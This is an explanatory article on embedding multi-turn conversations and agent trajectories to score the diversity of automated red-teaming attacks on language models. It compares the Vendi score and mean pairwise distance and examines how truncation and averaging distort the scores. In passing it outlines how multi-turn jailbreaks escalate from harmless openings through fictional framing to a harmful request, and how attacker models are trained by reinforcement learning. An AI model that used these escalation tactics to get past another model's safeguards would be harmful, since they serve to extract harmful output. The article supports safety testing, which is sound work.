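# Embedding multi-turn conversations and agent trajectories to measure their diversity

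## Conversations, embeddings and diversity scores

A diversity score is a single number that summarises how much the items in a collection differ from one another. Ecologists compute such scores for the species in a habitat, machine-learning researchers for sets of images, molecules or texts, and people who test the safety of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, for sets of conversations. Usually, a program first turns each conversation into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and then measures how far apart the vectors are. The second step can be done with a few standard formulas. The first is harder, because a conversation has speakers, an order and a length, and someone has to decide how much of that information the vector should include.

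### Why testers want varied conversations

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before other people do. Much of it is now automated. One language model, the attacker, writes messages meant to draw harmful output from another model, the target (called the "victim" in some papers). The intent is the harmful request that the attacker tries to get the target to answer.

In the simplest case, the attacker sends one message. In multi-turn red-teaming, it holds a conversation, which lets it spread its intent over several messages and adapt later messages to the target's earlier replies (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026). Crescendo, a widely used multi-turn method, starts with harmless questions and builds on the target's answers. *SoK* (2026) adds a judge that scores the output against the attacker's intent. The attack succeeds if the score reaches a set threshold before the attacker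 runs out of turns.

A turn is one message by one speaker, although *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and many other papers count a message and its reply as one turn. A conversation's trajectory is its full ordered record. The trajectory of an AI agent's run also includes the agent's tool calls and their results.

Testers usually report an attack success rate, which *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) defines as the fraction of attacks judged successful in eliciting undesirable behaviour. This rate doesn't measure how many different weaknesses the attacks found. A thousand near-copies of one attack test only one weakness, so if the target resists them all, the tester learns little beyond the fact that it resists that approach. *VERA-V* (2025) concludes that a test without diverse attacks can miss many of a model's weaknesses and overstate its robustness.

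Automatic attackers also tend to produce near-copies. Developers often train an attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever an attack works. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) observed in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* that such an attacker ends up repeating nearly the same successful attack. Tava (2026) measured this effect in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, using three training runs and eight sampled attacks for each of 26 harmful behaviours. After training, the attacks had only 61 to 63 percent of their original spread. First-attempt success against a frozen copy of the defending model rose by 58 to 81 percentage points over the same period, so the success rate alone would not have shown the loss of diversity.

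Testers need some measure of variety, but a high diversity score doesn't guarantee the kind of variety they want. One of Beutel and colleagues' attackers did well on traditional diversity metrics, but when they read its attacks, they found that it often relied on a rather small set of tactics.

### From text to distance

An encoder is a model that turns a text into a fixed-length vector, called the text's embedding. It reads the text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One common small encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, outputs 384 numbers whether the input is three words or three sentences. It was trained to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings.

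The standard way to compare two embeddings u and v is cosine distance:

distance(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, also called their cosine similarity. The distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for perpendicular ones and 2 for opposite ones.

Real attack messages occupy only part of this range. Song and colleagues generated attacks for 50 intents, labelled each attack by its strategy, and compared them under two encoders and two lists of strategies. Attacks with the same intent and strategy had an average cosine similarity of about 0.7. When only the strategy changed, similarity fell only to between 0.55 and 0.65. When only the intent changed, it fell to between 0.35 and 0.40, still well above the zero of perpendicular vectors. Similarity therefore depended far more on an attack's intent than on its strategy.

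This is a good reason to compare attacks only with others that share the same intent, as most red-teaming papers do. It also gives some support to the claim by Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, that embedding similarity may fail to capture meaningful variation in attack strategy. They treat the harm an attack elicits and the attack's style as two separate features, each with its own list of categories.

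### Mean pairwise distance and the Vendi score

The most common diversity score is mean pairwise distance, the average cosine distance over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of n items. For example, if two of three items have identical embeddings and the third item's embedding is perpendicular to both, the pairwise distances are 0, 1 and 1, so the mean is 2/3, or about 0.67.

Definitions vary slightly, so published figures may not be comparable. Some definitions average over all n² pairs, including each item paired with itself, which gives the same three items a score of 4/9, or 0.44.

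The Vendi score measures how many distinct items a set effectively contains. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) takes the idea from ecology, where the diversity of a habitat is the exponential of the entropy of its species distribution. Entropy here measures how evenly the habitat's population is divided among species. A habitat with n equally common species scores n, and the score drops towards 1 as one species makes up more of the population.

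Texts do not come sorted into species, so the calculation starts from similarities. It goes like this:

1. Build an n × n matrix K whose entry in row i and column j is the similarity of items i and j. Each item has similarity 1 to itself.
2. Divide K by n and find the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of the result. They are never negative and they add up to 1, so they can play the part of species shares.
3. Compute exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ), counting 0 log 0 as 0.

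For the three items above, the rows of K are (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and K/3 has eigenvalues 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The nonzero eigenvalues are the shares of the set that each kind of item makes up. Their entropy is about 0.637, and its exponential, the score, is about 1.89. The score is below 2 because the two kinds are not equally common. A set with two copies of each kind would score exactly 2, but its mean pairwise distance would still be 0.67.

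The two scores diverge more in larger sets. Suppose a tester has 100 attacks, made up of ten mutually perpendicular attacks repeated ten times each. The mean pairwise distance is 0.91, and it would rise only to 1 if all 100 were perpendicular. The Vendi score would rise from 10 to 100, in proportion to the number of distinct attacks. Friedman and Dieng found the same thing in real data on computer-generated molecules. One generator ranked among the most diverse by average dissimilarity but as the least diverse by Vendi score, because its output contained clusters of duplicates that were far from everything else. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) prefers the Vendi score because it reflects how many distinct ideas a set contains, not just their average distance from one another.

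In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 diversity measures on sets of 10,000 items. They varied the number, evenness or dissimilarity of topics, one at a time, and checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. Several measures did better than mean pairwise distance on all three tests. On sentences from Wikipedia, graph entropy did best, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the true order, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score. They advise against using mean pairwise distance, though some of its weaknesses shrank when they changed the encoder. They tested only single sentences and leave open whether the ranking of measures holds for longer texts, which would include conversations.

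The Vendi score also depends on the encoder, so *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compares systems only under the same encoder. Rankings can be more stable than the scores themselves. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, the competing systems ranked in much the same order under five encoders, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 against the main encoder.

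### What goes into the vector

Both formulas use only the similarities between vectors. If two different conversations have identical vectors, their distance is 0, and the Vendi score treats them as one item that occurs twice. Switching scores therefore cannot recover a difference that the representation has lost. Su and colleagues saw a version of this problem when they swapped in an encoder trained to register writing style. No measure built on that encoder could capture diversity of meaning.

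Measuring the diversity of conversations mostly involves decisions made before computing the score, such as which speakers' messages to include. *TROJail* (2025) embeds only the attacker's messages, whereas *PLAGUE* (2025) treats the full dialogue, including the target's replies, as one item. Leaving out the replies limits the score to the attacker's behaviour, which is usually what the tester wants to vary. Including them records how the target reacted, but replies can be much longer than the attacker's messages, so the vector may mostly reflect the target's prose.

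Diversity scores also depend on which part of an attack is embedded. *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that first writes a plan for each attack (a persona, a context and an approach) and then carries it out in conversation. Both stages were scored with the same encoder. The plans had a diversity of 0.702, against 0.278 for an earlier method called ActorAttack, and the attacker's messages had a diversity of 0.466, against 0.288. X-Teaming therefore scores as two and a half times as diverse as ActorAttack when plans are compared, but only about 1.6 times as diverse when messages are compared.

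Diversity scores from different papers may not be comparable, because they can be calculated on different kinds of samples. *SEMA* (2026) reports a score of 0.38 for its own attacks and concludes that it lies between ActorAttack and X-Teaming. That score comes from pooling the output of 14 separately trained attackers, while Rahman and colleagues compared three random successful messages for each of 40 harmful behaviours. The ordering may well be right, but we can't infer it from scores calculated on such different samples.

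*SEMA-Auto* (2026) averages the distances between the attacker's messages within a single trajectory. This measures variety within one conversation rather than across conversations, so an attacker could score well by running the same wide-ranging conversation every time.

The decision to ignore order is the easiest one to make by accident, because averaging several vectors gives the same result whatever order they come in.

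Conversations also vary a good deal in length. The successful attacks of Rahman and colleagues took about four exchanges and averaged roughly 1,600 to 5,300 tokens, depending on the target. Encoders accept a limited number of tokens, and software commonly truncates longer text by dropping the rest. When conversations have different numbers of turns, it is also unclear what to compare the extra turns with. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) avoids both problems for its very long transcripts by cutting them into blocks of equal token count and comparing equal numbers of blocks from early and late in each run, though a block can begin or end in the middle of a message.

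### Four example conversations

A small artificial example makes these decisions easier to check. Let N, F and R be perpendicular unit vectors. N stands for a neutral question, F for a message that sets up a fictional framing, and R for the explicit harmful request. Each conversation below lists only the attacker's turns.

| Conversation | Attacker's turns, in order | Description |
|---|---|---|
| A | N, F, R | neutral opening, framing, request |
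| B | R, F, N | A in reverse |
| C | N, N, R | no framing |
| D | N, N, F, R | A with one turn of delay |

Real messages on one intent would be much more alike than this, as Song and colleagues' similarity measurements show. Perpendicular vectors exaggerate the distances, but they keep the arithmetic short and make it obvious when a method treats two different conversations as the same.

Most testers would count A and B as two attacks, even though they contain exactly the same messages, because A works up to the request and B opens with it. A target that refuses explicit requests will probably refuse B at once, so the rest of that conversation follows a refusal. A tester would also call A and C different. Both reach the request from a harmless opening, but only A relies on fiction, and a target may be weak against fictional framing without being weak against a plain request after small talk.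 C and D differ in the same way. B differs from C and D for the same reason it differs from A.

The remaining pair, A and D, is the most likely to be near-copies. Their escalation paths, the ordered steps from the opening to the harmful request, are the same except that D has one extra turn with a neutral question.

Some testers would keep D, though. *MT-JailBench* (2026) compared an attacker using a list of explicit strategies with one that followed a single fixed strategy and varied only through random sampling, and concluded that the single strategy could cover the space of attacks effectively. Variation within a strategy can be useful. A longer harmless opening, for example, might itself make some targets more compliant, and a tester who suspects this would want both A and D. For that tester, the distance between A and D should be small but not zero, and smaller than the distance from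 A to B or from A to C.

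## Embedding the whole transcript, and what truncation removes

The most direct way to get one vector for a conversation is to give an encoder the whole conversation as a single text, which produces a full-transcript embedding. This makes it possible to compare two conversations without pairing up their turns, and the vector can reflect the order of the messages because the encoder receives them in order. However, some of the most popular encoders process only the first few hundred tokens by default, and successful multi-turn attacks often run to thousands.

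### Making one text, then one vector

Embedding a whole transcript requires joining its messages into one text, usually in order and with a label for each speaker. Without labels, only the wording shows whether a sentence was the attacker's request or part of the target's answer. But labels also add the same words to every transcript, which makes all transcripts slightly more alike. A few newer encoders accept chat-style messages directly. Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models*, a documentation page for a widely used encoder library, presents this feature mainly as a way to combine text with images.

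When a reply scores too low, the attack method in *PLAGUE* removes that exchange from the target's history but keeps it in the attacker's, then tries again. One attack therefore has two transcripts, one with the failed attempts and one without. Two attacks could have identical final dialogues even if the target refused three times during one of them.

Once there is a single text, a typical encoder processes it like this:

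1. Split the text into tokens and drop any beyond the limit.
2. Give each token a vector that depends on the token, its position and the tokens around it.
3. Average the token vectors into one vector. This is called mean pooling.
4. Scale the result to length 1.

The model card Sentence Transformers' *all-mpnet-base-v2* includes code for the last two steps.

Step 2 takes order into account, so conversation A (neutral question, framing, request) and its reversal B will normally get different vectors, even though the average in step 3 ignores order. Mean pooling also gives every token the same weight. If the attacker writes 30 tokens and the target answers with 600, about 95 percent of the token vectors in the average belong to the target.

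### How PLAGUE scores full dialogues

*PLAGUE* uses full-transcript embeddings to compare attack methods. It runs three parallel trials on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and groups the successful attacks by intent. If φ(x) is the embedding of dialogue x, the score for a group of m dialogues is:

diversity = 1 − (1/P) Σ φ(xᵢ) · φ(xⱼ) / (‖φ(xᵢ)‖² ‖φ(xⱼ)‖²)

The sum runs over all P = m(m − 1)/2 pairs. The formula is mean pairwise distance except for the squares in the denominator, which look like a misprint, since cosine similarity divides by the unsquared lengths. The squares make no difference when every vector has length 1, but if the vectors had length 2, two identical dialogues would be 0.75 apart instead of 0.

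A group needs at least two successful attacks to form a pair, so a stronger attacker is scored on more intents, including harder ones. The comparison includes ActorBreaker, a later version of the ActorAttack method that X-Teaming outscored. Against OpenAI's o3 model, ActorBreaker succeeded on 32 percent of intents and PLAGUE on 66 percent, by the stricter of two success measures. If every intent were equally hard and those rates held in each trial, ActorBreaker would succeed at least twice on about 24 percent of intents, and PLAGUE on about 73 percent. The gap is probably smaller because real intents vary in difficulty, but the two diversity scores still cover different sets of intents.

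ActorBreaker scored higher on diversity than *PLAGUE*. Its planner builds each attack around a different persona. When PLAGUE adopted that planner, its diversity rose by 15.47 percent with almost no loss of success, but stayed below ActorBreaker's. The new planner may not account for the whole increase, because the modified version also ran without PLAGUE's strategy library. That library shows the planner examples of plans that worked on similar intents, which could easily make new plans resemble old ones.

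It is also unclear how much of each dialogue the score covers. *PLAGUE* identifies its encoder only as MiniLMv2, a family of compressed language models, and gives no token limit, so the software may have truncated the dialogues. In the one full attack that the paper prints, the attacker opens with a harmless 20-word question, and the target replies with more than 200 words of technical lists. A 256-token limit would fall inside that reply, and the attacker's other two messages would have no effect on the vector.

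### Token limits and the length of attacks

The length limits of common encoders are easy to get wrong because one model can have several. Tom Aarsen, who answers questions for Sentence Transformers on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, has explained these limits in various forum threads.

The library limits all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to 256 tokens. The architecture can take 512, but the lower limit has priority, as Aarsen says in *the config states 512, which one is correct?*. The lower limit applies only within the library. In *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*, the user luciancap001 reports loading the model through a more general package and finding that it accepted up to 512 tokens. Two teams that load the same encoder through different packages can therefore get different vectors for the same transcripts.

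all-MiniLM-L12-v2 has a lower maximum input length, 128 tokens. Aarsen says in *Different Input Lengths* that embeddings get much worse beyond that point and that the model crashes past 512. The model card for all-mpnet-base-v2 gives a limit of 384, and that model also fails past 512. One user reports in *max model size / max seq length* that its default changed from 384 to 512 without their doing anything.

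Rahman and colleagues report that X-Teaming's successful attacks averaged 1,647 tokens against a version of Llama 3 8B with extra safety training, 2,649 against GPT-4o and 5,330 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table shows how much of a conversation of each length would fit within each limit. The shares are approximate because different models split text into tokens differently.

| Encoder | Token limit | Share of 1,647 tokens | Share of 2,649 tokens | Share of 5,330 tokens |
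|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 128 | 8% | 5% | 2% |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 256 | 16% | 10% | 5% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 384 | 23% | 14% | 7% |
| Any of these at its maximum | 512 | 31% | 19% | 10% |

X-Teaming's diversity scores don't use whole transcripts, but its transcript lengths are a fair guide to how much text a full-transcript embedding would have to cover. Attacks on GPT-4o averaged about four exchanges of roughly 660 tokens each. If the exchanges were equally long, a 512-token limit would cut the text off before the attacker's second message.

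The share of the transcript that the vector covers also depends on how much the target writes. With a 256-token limit, the vector would cover about three times as large a share of an average attack on the safety-trained Llama model as of one on Gemini. Comparing attack diversity across those targets would therefore partly measure how long their responses are.

Truncation produces no warning. The thread *"max_seq_length": 512 in sentence_bert_config.json* begins with a complaint that the library silently cuts text at 256 tokens, and a request to raise the limit. Aarsen replied that the limit was deliberate, and tested other limits on TREC-COVID, a search benchmark with many texts longer than 256 tokens. He used NDCG@10, which measures how well the top ten search results are ranked, with 1 as a perfect score. Raising the limit to 512 tokens lowered the score from 0.472 to 0.461. Lowering the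 limit raised the score to 0.513 at 128 tokens and to a peak of 0.597 at 32.

His explanation is that the encoder had not learned to handle long inputs. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 was trained on texts limited to 128 tokens, and Aarsen says in *Embeddings quality for inputs longer than 128 tokens* that the model tends to do poorly on inputs of 128 to 256 tokens. Turning off truncation would therefore produce a vector that covers more text but represents it less well.

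Truncation may still be harmful for conversations, despite the 32-token result. Search mostly depends on a document's topic, which a sentence or two is often enough to identify. But a tester comparing attacks on one intent already knows the topic, and the interesting differences are in the steps each conversation takes toward that intent.

### When only the opening counts

Multi-turn attacks tend to start with their least informative part. For example, PLAGUE's planner writes a list of questions that starts with a benign one and ends with the actual request. If the software cuts off the end of the transcript, it removes the request, the last steps towards it and the target's final answer.

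Suppose the limit leaves room for only one attacker turn in each of the four example conversations. Truncation then reduces A, C and D to the neutral question N, so the distance between any two of them is 0. B opens with the request, so its distance from each of the others is 1. The mean pairwise distance is 0.5, and all of it comes from the three pairs that include B.

Keeping only two turns can place different conversations closer together than near-copies. With a plain average of the remaining turns, the distance between C and D is 0 because both are reduced to two neutral questions, although only D goes on to use a fictional framing. The near-copies A and D are 0.29 apart.

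Truncated transcripts give a score for the diversity of the conversations' openings, which can be higher or lower than the diversity of the full conversations. The score will be too high if an attacker opens each conversation with a new persona but always ends with the same request, and too low if the attacker uses one stock opening and continues it in ten different ways.

Some testers deliberately measure the diversity of only the opening messages. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025) describe a system that generates "conversation starters" and then continues each one to five exchanges in total, with another language model writing the later messages. They used all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to measure the diversity of four sets of starters. So that larger sets would have no advantage, they sampled ten starters in each of seven safety categories,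 averaged the pairwise cosine distances, and repeated this 100 times before averaging across categories.

| Source of starters | Number of starters | Mean cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 117 | 0.84 |
| Multi-Jail, a public benchmark | 178 | 0.79 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 490 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 700 | 0.74 |

These figures are much higher than X-Teaming's 0.466 for attacker messages, but the difference is weak evidence about which attacks are more varied. Singhania and colleagues compared starters within a broad category such as privacy or misinformation, so the distances include differences in intent. The human score is also slightly unreliable because three of the seven human categories had fewer than ten starters to sample from. Those samples either were smaller or contained repeats, and repeats would lower the score.

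The measure describes the starters reasonably well, and it matters whether a starter avoids refusal. The attacks succeeded in 54.7 percent of conversations across all languages and models, but in only 6.64 percent of those where the target refused the opening message.

The rest of the conversation matters too. In English, leaving out the two smallest target models, the success rate rose from 21 percent after the first exchange to 36 percent after the fifth, so roughly two in five of the eventual successes came after the opening exchange. One model, Mixtral-8x7B, wrote all the later attacker messages from the same simple instructions. If it tended to press the target in the same way, the same follow-ups could recur across hundreds of conversations without changing the diversity score.

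### Why a longer limit is not enough

An encoder that accepts thousands of tokens could embed most of these transcripts whole, but it might not give each part its due weight.

In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) took 200 texts from each of five collections, including research papers, essays, product reviews and Reddit posts. They inserted meaningless placeholder text at the beginning, middle or end of each one. Inserting it at the beginning lowered the embedding's cosine similarity to the original by up to 12.3 percent more than inserting it at the end, and by up to 8.5 percent more than inserting it in the middle.

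The size of the effect depended on how the encoder represents position. The table gives the average similarity to the original after an insertion about a fifth as long as the text.

| Position method | Inserted at the start | Inserted at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute: each position has its own vector | 0.885 | 0.963 |
| Rotary: position rotates the token's vector | 0.819 | 0.968 |
| ALiBi: distance between tokens changes how much they influence each other | 0.981 | 0.999 |

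Deleting text gave similar results. When Lee and colleagues removed half the sentences from the beginning, the median similarity was 10.6 percent lower than when they removed half from the end. Removing half the text from the middle still left a median similarity of 95 percent. This last result is more worrying when embedding multi-turn attacks, because much of the escalation happens in the middle.

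Truncation may account for part of the measured bias toward the beginning of a text. The researchers cut off the end of any text that was too long for an encoder. If a text already filled the window, anything inserted at the end would be cut and the vector wouldn't change, while anything inserted at the beginning would push original text out. The experiment would then show a strong bias toward the beginning even if the encoder weighted everything it read equally.

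Lee and colleagues also tried to rebuild each document's embedding as a weighted sum of the embeddings of its sentences. On average, the best weighted sum accounted for 87.6 percent of the variation in the document vector, and earlier sentences tended to get larger weights. This pattern survived when they shuffled the sentences first, so it doesn't just reflect writers' habit of putting important points at the start. However, the correlation between a sentence's position and its weight in the shuffled texts was only between −0.08 and −0.13, so position explained less than 2 percent of the differences in weight.

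They suspect that training causes this. Developers usually cut off the ends of long training texts, so the encoder has less training on later positions. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training an encoder without truncation.

The weighted sum is a simple way to model full-transcript embeddings of the four example conversations. Each vector is a sum of the attacker's turns, with weights that fall from one position to the next. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, A becomes 4N + 3F + 2R and B becomes 4R + 3F + 2N. Their similarity is 25/29, so their distance is about 0.14. The next table compares these steep weights with gentler ones of 10, 9, 8 and 7.

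| Pair | Distance most testers would want | Gentle weights | Steep weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (reversed order) | Large | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| A and C (framing removed) | Large | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| A and D (one turn of delay) | Small | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| C and D (framing added) | Large | 0.07 | 0.05 |

With gentle weights, reversing the whole attack moves the vector less than adding one neutral question does. In this simple model, steeper weights make the vector more sensitive to order only by shrinking the contribution of later turns. D's framing comes third, so it counts for little, and C and D end up as the closest pair in the table. A real encoder also lets tokens affect one another's vectors, so it could register order in other ways, but its training doesn't necessarily encourage that. The model card for all-mpnet-base-v2 describes an encoder for sentences and short paragraphs, trained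 on about a billion pairs of texts, such as Reddit comments or duplicate questions, to pick out a text's true partner from a random selection. It could do this well without learning how the order of turns changes a conversation.

### Keeping the end, splitting the text, or using a longer window

One simple remedy is to drop the beginning of the transcript instead of the end. In the example, averaging only the last two attacker turns makes A and D coincide and puts every other pair 0.5 apart, which is the result most testers would want. But attacks that differ only in their openings then look identical.

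A more basic problem with real dialogues is that the target writes the last message. The final reply in PLAGUE's printed example is several hundred words long and ends with checks and warnings. An embedding of the last 256 tokens would reflect nothing the attacker wrote, and two quite different attacks could look similar because the target ended both replies with similar disclaimers.

Leaving out the replies works better if the tester only wants to compare attackers. The three attacker messages in that example total about 80 words, which fits within 256 tokens. Testers who need the replies could shorten each one to a fixed length before joining the messages, so that long replies don't push later attacker messages past the token limit. But they would have to decide in advance which part of a reply matters.

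Splitting the transcript into chunks keeps all of the text. At 256 tokens per chunk, an average attack on GPT-4o would need 11 chunks, and one on Gemini 2.0 Flash would need 21. The tester then has several vectors per conversation and must either average them, which discards their order, or compare them in sequence. If encoders give more weight to the beginning of their input, the text at the start of each chunk will count for more. A slightly longer reply early in the conversation will shift every later boundary and so change which text that is. Splitting between messages avoids these arbitrary cuts, though a long reply may still need several chunks.

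Long-context encoders avoid both the cuts and the choice of which end to keep, and they are the best of these options for whole transcripts. *PLAGUE* already uses a newer encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, to find stored strategies for similar intents, though it scores diversity with MiniLMv2. Among long-context encoders, the ALiBi encoders showed the least position bias, but their embeddings might also barely change when a short message changes the whole direction of an attack. When Lee and colleagues added meaningless text to the end of a document, making it a fifth longer, the embedding's similarity to the original was still 0.999. A real request might move the vector further than this filler did.

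Before trusting a score, a tester can check how much the embedding changes when part of a transcript changes. The tester replaces only the last attacker message and its reply in a few transcripts, then measures the distance between the embeddings of the original and edited versions. The tester then repeats this with the first exchange replaced, and again with the middle exchanges reordered. If the distances are close to zero for changes the tester cares about, the encoder is unsuitable for that purpose, however many tokens it accepts.

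## Averaging the embeddings of the turns

Mean pooling of turns runs the encoder on each message separately and averages the results. It repeats, one level up, what most encoders already do with tokens. For a conversation of T turns with embeddings e₁, …, e_T, the conversation's vector is

v = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T) / T

Embedding each turn separately applies the token limit to one message at a time, which avoids most truncation. The attacker's last request contributes to the final vector however much text comes before it. A long reply can still be cut off. The final reply in PLAGUE's example is several hundred words long and would lose its end at a limit of 256 tokens.

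Some evidence suggests that averaging the turns' embeddings works better than embedding the whole transcript. *DialFork* (Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello et al., 2026) found that, with all seven encoders tested, averaging was better at ranking service dialogues by how far they had strayed from their intended procedure.

A tester can weight the turns before averaging them. Token weighting multiplies each turn's vector by the turn's length, so long messages count for more, and position weighting multiplies it by the turn's number, so later turns count for more. Speaker pooling averages each speaker's turns separately and then adds the two results. *Dyship* (2026), which predicts from recorded speech how well two people know each other, keeps the two speakers' averages as a pair instead of adding them. The tester can also average only the attacker's turns.

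### Losing the order

The table gives the distances between the four example conversations. For the last column, the first turn's embedding is multiplied by 1, the second's by 2, and so on.

| Pair | Distance most testers would want | Equal weights | Rising weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (reversed order) | Large | 0 | 0.29 |
| A and C (framing removed) | Large | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| A and D (one turn of delay) | Small | 0.06 | 0.04 |
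| C and D (framing added) | Large | 0.09 | 0.15 |

With equal weights, A and B get the same embedding, and a better encoder won't separate them if it encodes each turn on its own. Averaging also places the near-copies A and D almost as far apart as C and D, which use different strategies.

Rising weights fix both problems here, but not in general. The sequences N, N, F and F, F, N both add up to 3N + 3F, so they get the same vector. Rising weights also give more influence to the end of the conversation, where attacks with the same intent tend to make similar requests. *Causal Emotion Recognition in Conversation* (2026) compared plain and position-weighted averages and found no significant difference in accuracy (81.9 against 81.6 percent with four emotion categories). This is weak evidence for our purpose, since recognising an emotion may not require knowing the order of the turns.

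Averaging also discards how much the turns differ from one another. An attack that alternates between neutral questions and fictional framing has the same average direction as one where every message mixes the two equally.

*Why Mean Pooling Works* (Hara, Kurita et al., 2026) measured this loss for tokens inside an encoder. Its score ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when two texts have similar averages but differently spread token vectors. On pairs of Wikipedia texts, the encoder GTE-base scored 0.018, against 0.396 for the model it was built from. Hara and colleagues explain that training had pulled each text's token vectors close together, so averaging lost little information about their spread. But all-MiniLM-L12-v2 scored 0.313, worse than the model it was built from. The explanation also doesn't carry over to turns, because there is no reason to expect an encoder that reads each message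 separately to place a harmless opening close to the request that follows it.

Randorithms' *Why is it Okay to Average Embeddings?* (2020) argues more generally for averaging, because two unrelated collections of vectors are very unlikely to have similar averages in a space with hundreds of dimensions. This is a good reason to trust averages to distinguish conversations on different topics. The argument doesn't apply to attacks on the same intent, which are closely related and may even share whole messages.

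One remedy is to describe the conversation's path as well as its average. *PsychoPass* (2026) treats each Crescendo attack as a path through embedding space and measures the path's length, net drift from start to finish, and directness. These measurements can distinguish a wandering attack from a direct one with the same average, but they can't distinguish A from B, because a path has the same length and net drift in either direction.

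### Why longer conversations look more alike

Averaging also makes distances depend on the number of turns. Suppose each turn's embedding is the conversation's centre μ plus an independent random deviation with mean zero. Let s² be the expected squared length of a deviation.

1. Averaging T independent deviations divides their variance by T, so the conversation's average has total variance s²/T around μ.
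2. When we subtract the averages of two independent conversations, their variances add, which gives 2s²/T.
3. The expected squared length of a random vector is the squared length of its mean plus its total variance.

Therefore

E‖v₁ − v₂‖² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + 2s²/T

If the squared distance between the centres is 0.5 and s² is 1, the expected squared distance between the averaged embeddings is 1.5 at two turns and 0.7 at ten. It falls by more than half even though the centres haven't moved.

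Cosine distance shrinks too. If every turn embedding has length 1 and both centres have squared length m, then s² = 1 − m, and the distance between the averages is roughly

1 − (μ₁ · μ₂) / (m + (1 − m)/T)

With m = 0.5 and μ₁ · μ₂ = 0.4, this is about 0.47 at two turns and 0.27 at ten, and it approaches 0.2 as conversations lengthen. An attacker that takes ten turns would therefore look much less diverse than one that takes two, even if their conversations had equally varied centres. If successful attacks differ in length from failed ones, scoring only the successes adds another bias.

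Green, Hobbs and colleagues (2025) derive the same effect for averaged vectors in general in *Measuring Distances in High Dimensional Spaces*. For conversations of different lengths, the extra term is s²/T₁ + s²/T₂, so the shorter conversation contributes most of it. They demonstrated this with embeddings of the word "children" in tweets, split into random groups whose true difference was zero. Groups split 90 to 10 looked farther apart than groups split 50 to 50. By the formula, their squared distance should be about 2.8 times as large. With a bigger sample, both distances shrank, but their ratio stayed about the same.

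Their correction estimates the extra variance from the data and subtracts it. This works on average for squared distances, and it reduces the bias in cosine similarity but doesn't fully remove it. With only a few turns, the estimate is too noisy to use on a single pair. For example, it changes the squared distance between A and C from 0.22 to −0.33. Comparing conversations with equal numbers of turns is simpler. The correction is only appropriate if the tester cares about the centres. A tester who cares about the actual messages would count their scatter as part of the diversity and may not want to subtract it.

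The 2s²/T term is correct only if the deviations of different turns are independent. In real conversations they are likely to be correlated, because each message responds to the one before it. If every pair of turns has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is s²(1 + (T − 1)ρ)/T, which never falls below ρs². With ρ = 0.3, the squared distance in the first example falls only from 1.8 at two turns to 1.24 at ten.

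The speakers can also influence each other. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) found that when two models talk to each other, their turns converge in embedding space, and that the overall trend held under a second encoder.

The assumption of a fixed centre can also fail. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with a language model, found that conversations drifted continuously away from their opening context in one experimental condition, and escalating attacks are designed to drift. A fixed centre may be reasonable for ordinary use, since users' current and next messages had largely the same distribution in *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a collection of real user chats.

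Deviations can also be correlated between conversations. If two attacks end with the same request, the request cancels when we subtract their averages, so the distance between them is smaller than the formula predicts. A and B are the extreme case. They share all their messages, so their distance is exactly zero.

### Whose words to include

The target's replies can easily dominate the average. Suppose the target answers every attacker turn in A and C with the same stock refusal, whose embedding is perpendicular to N, F and R. The attackers differ as much as before, but the distance between the two conversations depends heavily on how the tester handles the replies.

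| Treatment of the replies | Distance from A to C |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.23 |
| Average each speaker's turns, scale both averages to length 1, then add them | 0.11 |
| Count every turn once | 0.07 |
| Weight turns by tokens, with replies ten times as long as the attacker's messages | 0.001 |

Token weighting distorts the average most because it gives the refusals ten times the weight of the attacks, but the refusals also dominate when every turn has equal weight. Averaging different vectors gives a shorter vector than averaging identical ones: A's attacker turns average to length 0.58, while the three identical refusals average to length 1. The more repetitive speaker therefore has more influence on the direction of the combined vector. Speaker pooling doesn't fix this unless the tester also scales the two speakers' averages to the same length before adding them. Without that scaling,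 it gives the same direction as the plain average when the speakers alternate and each turn has one embedding.

To measure the diversity of attacks, it is usually better to average only the attacker's turns. This keeps stock replies out of the score and avoids nearly all truncation. There is also some evidence from ordinary conversations that the human side varies more. *The AI's Poker Face* found that, in every condition, users moved farther through embedding space than the model did.

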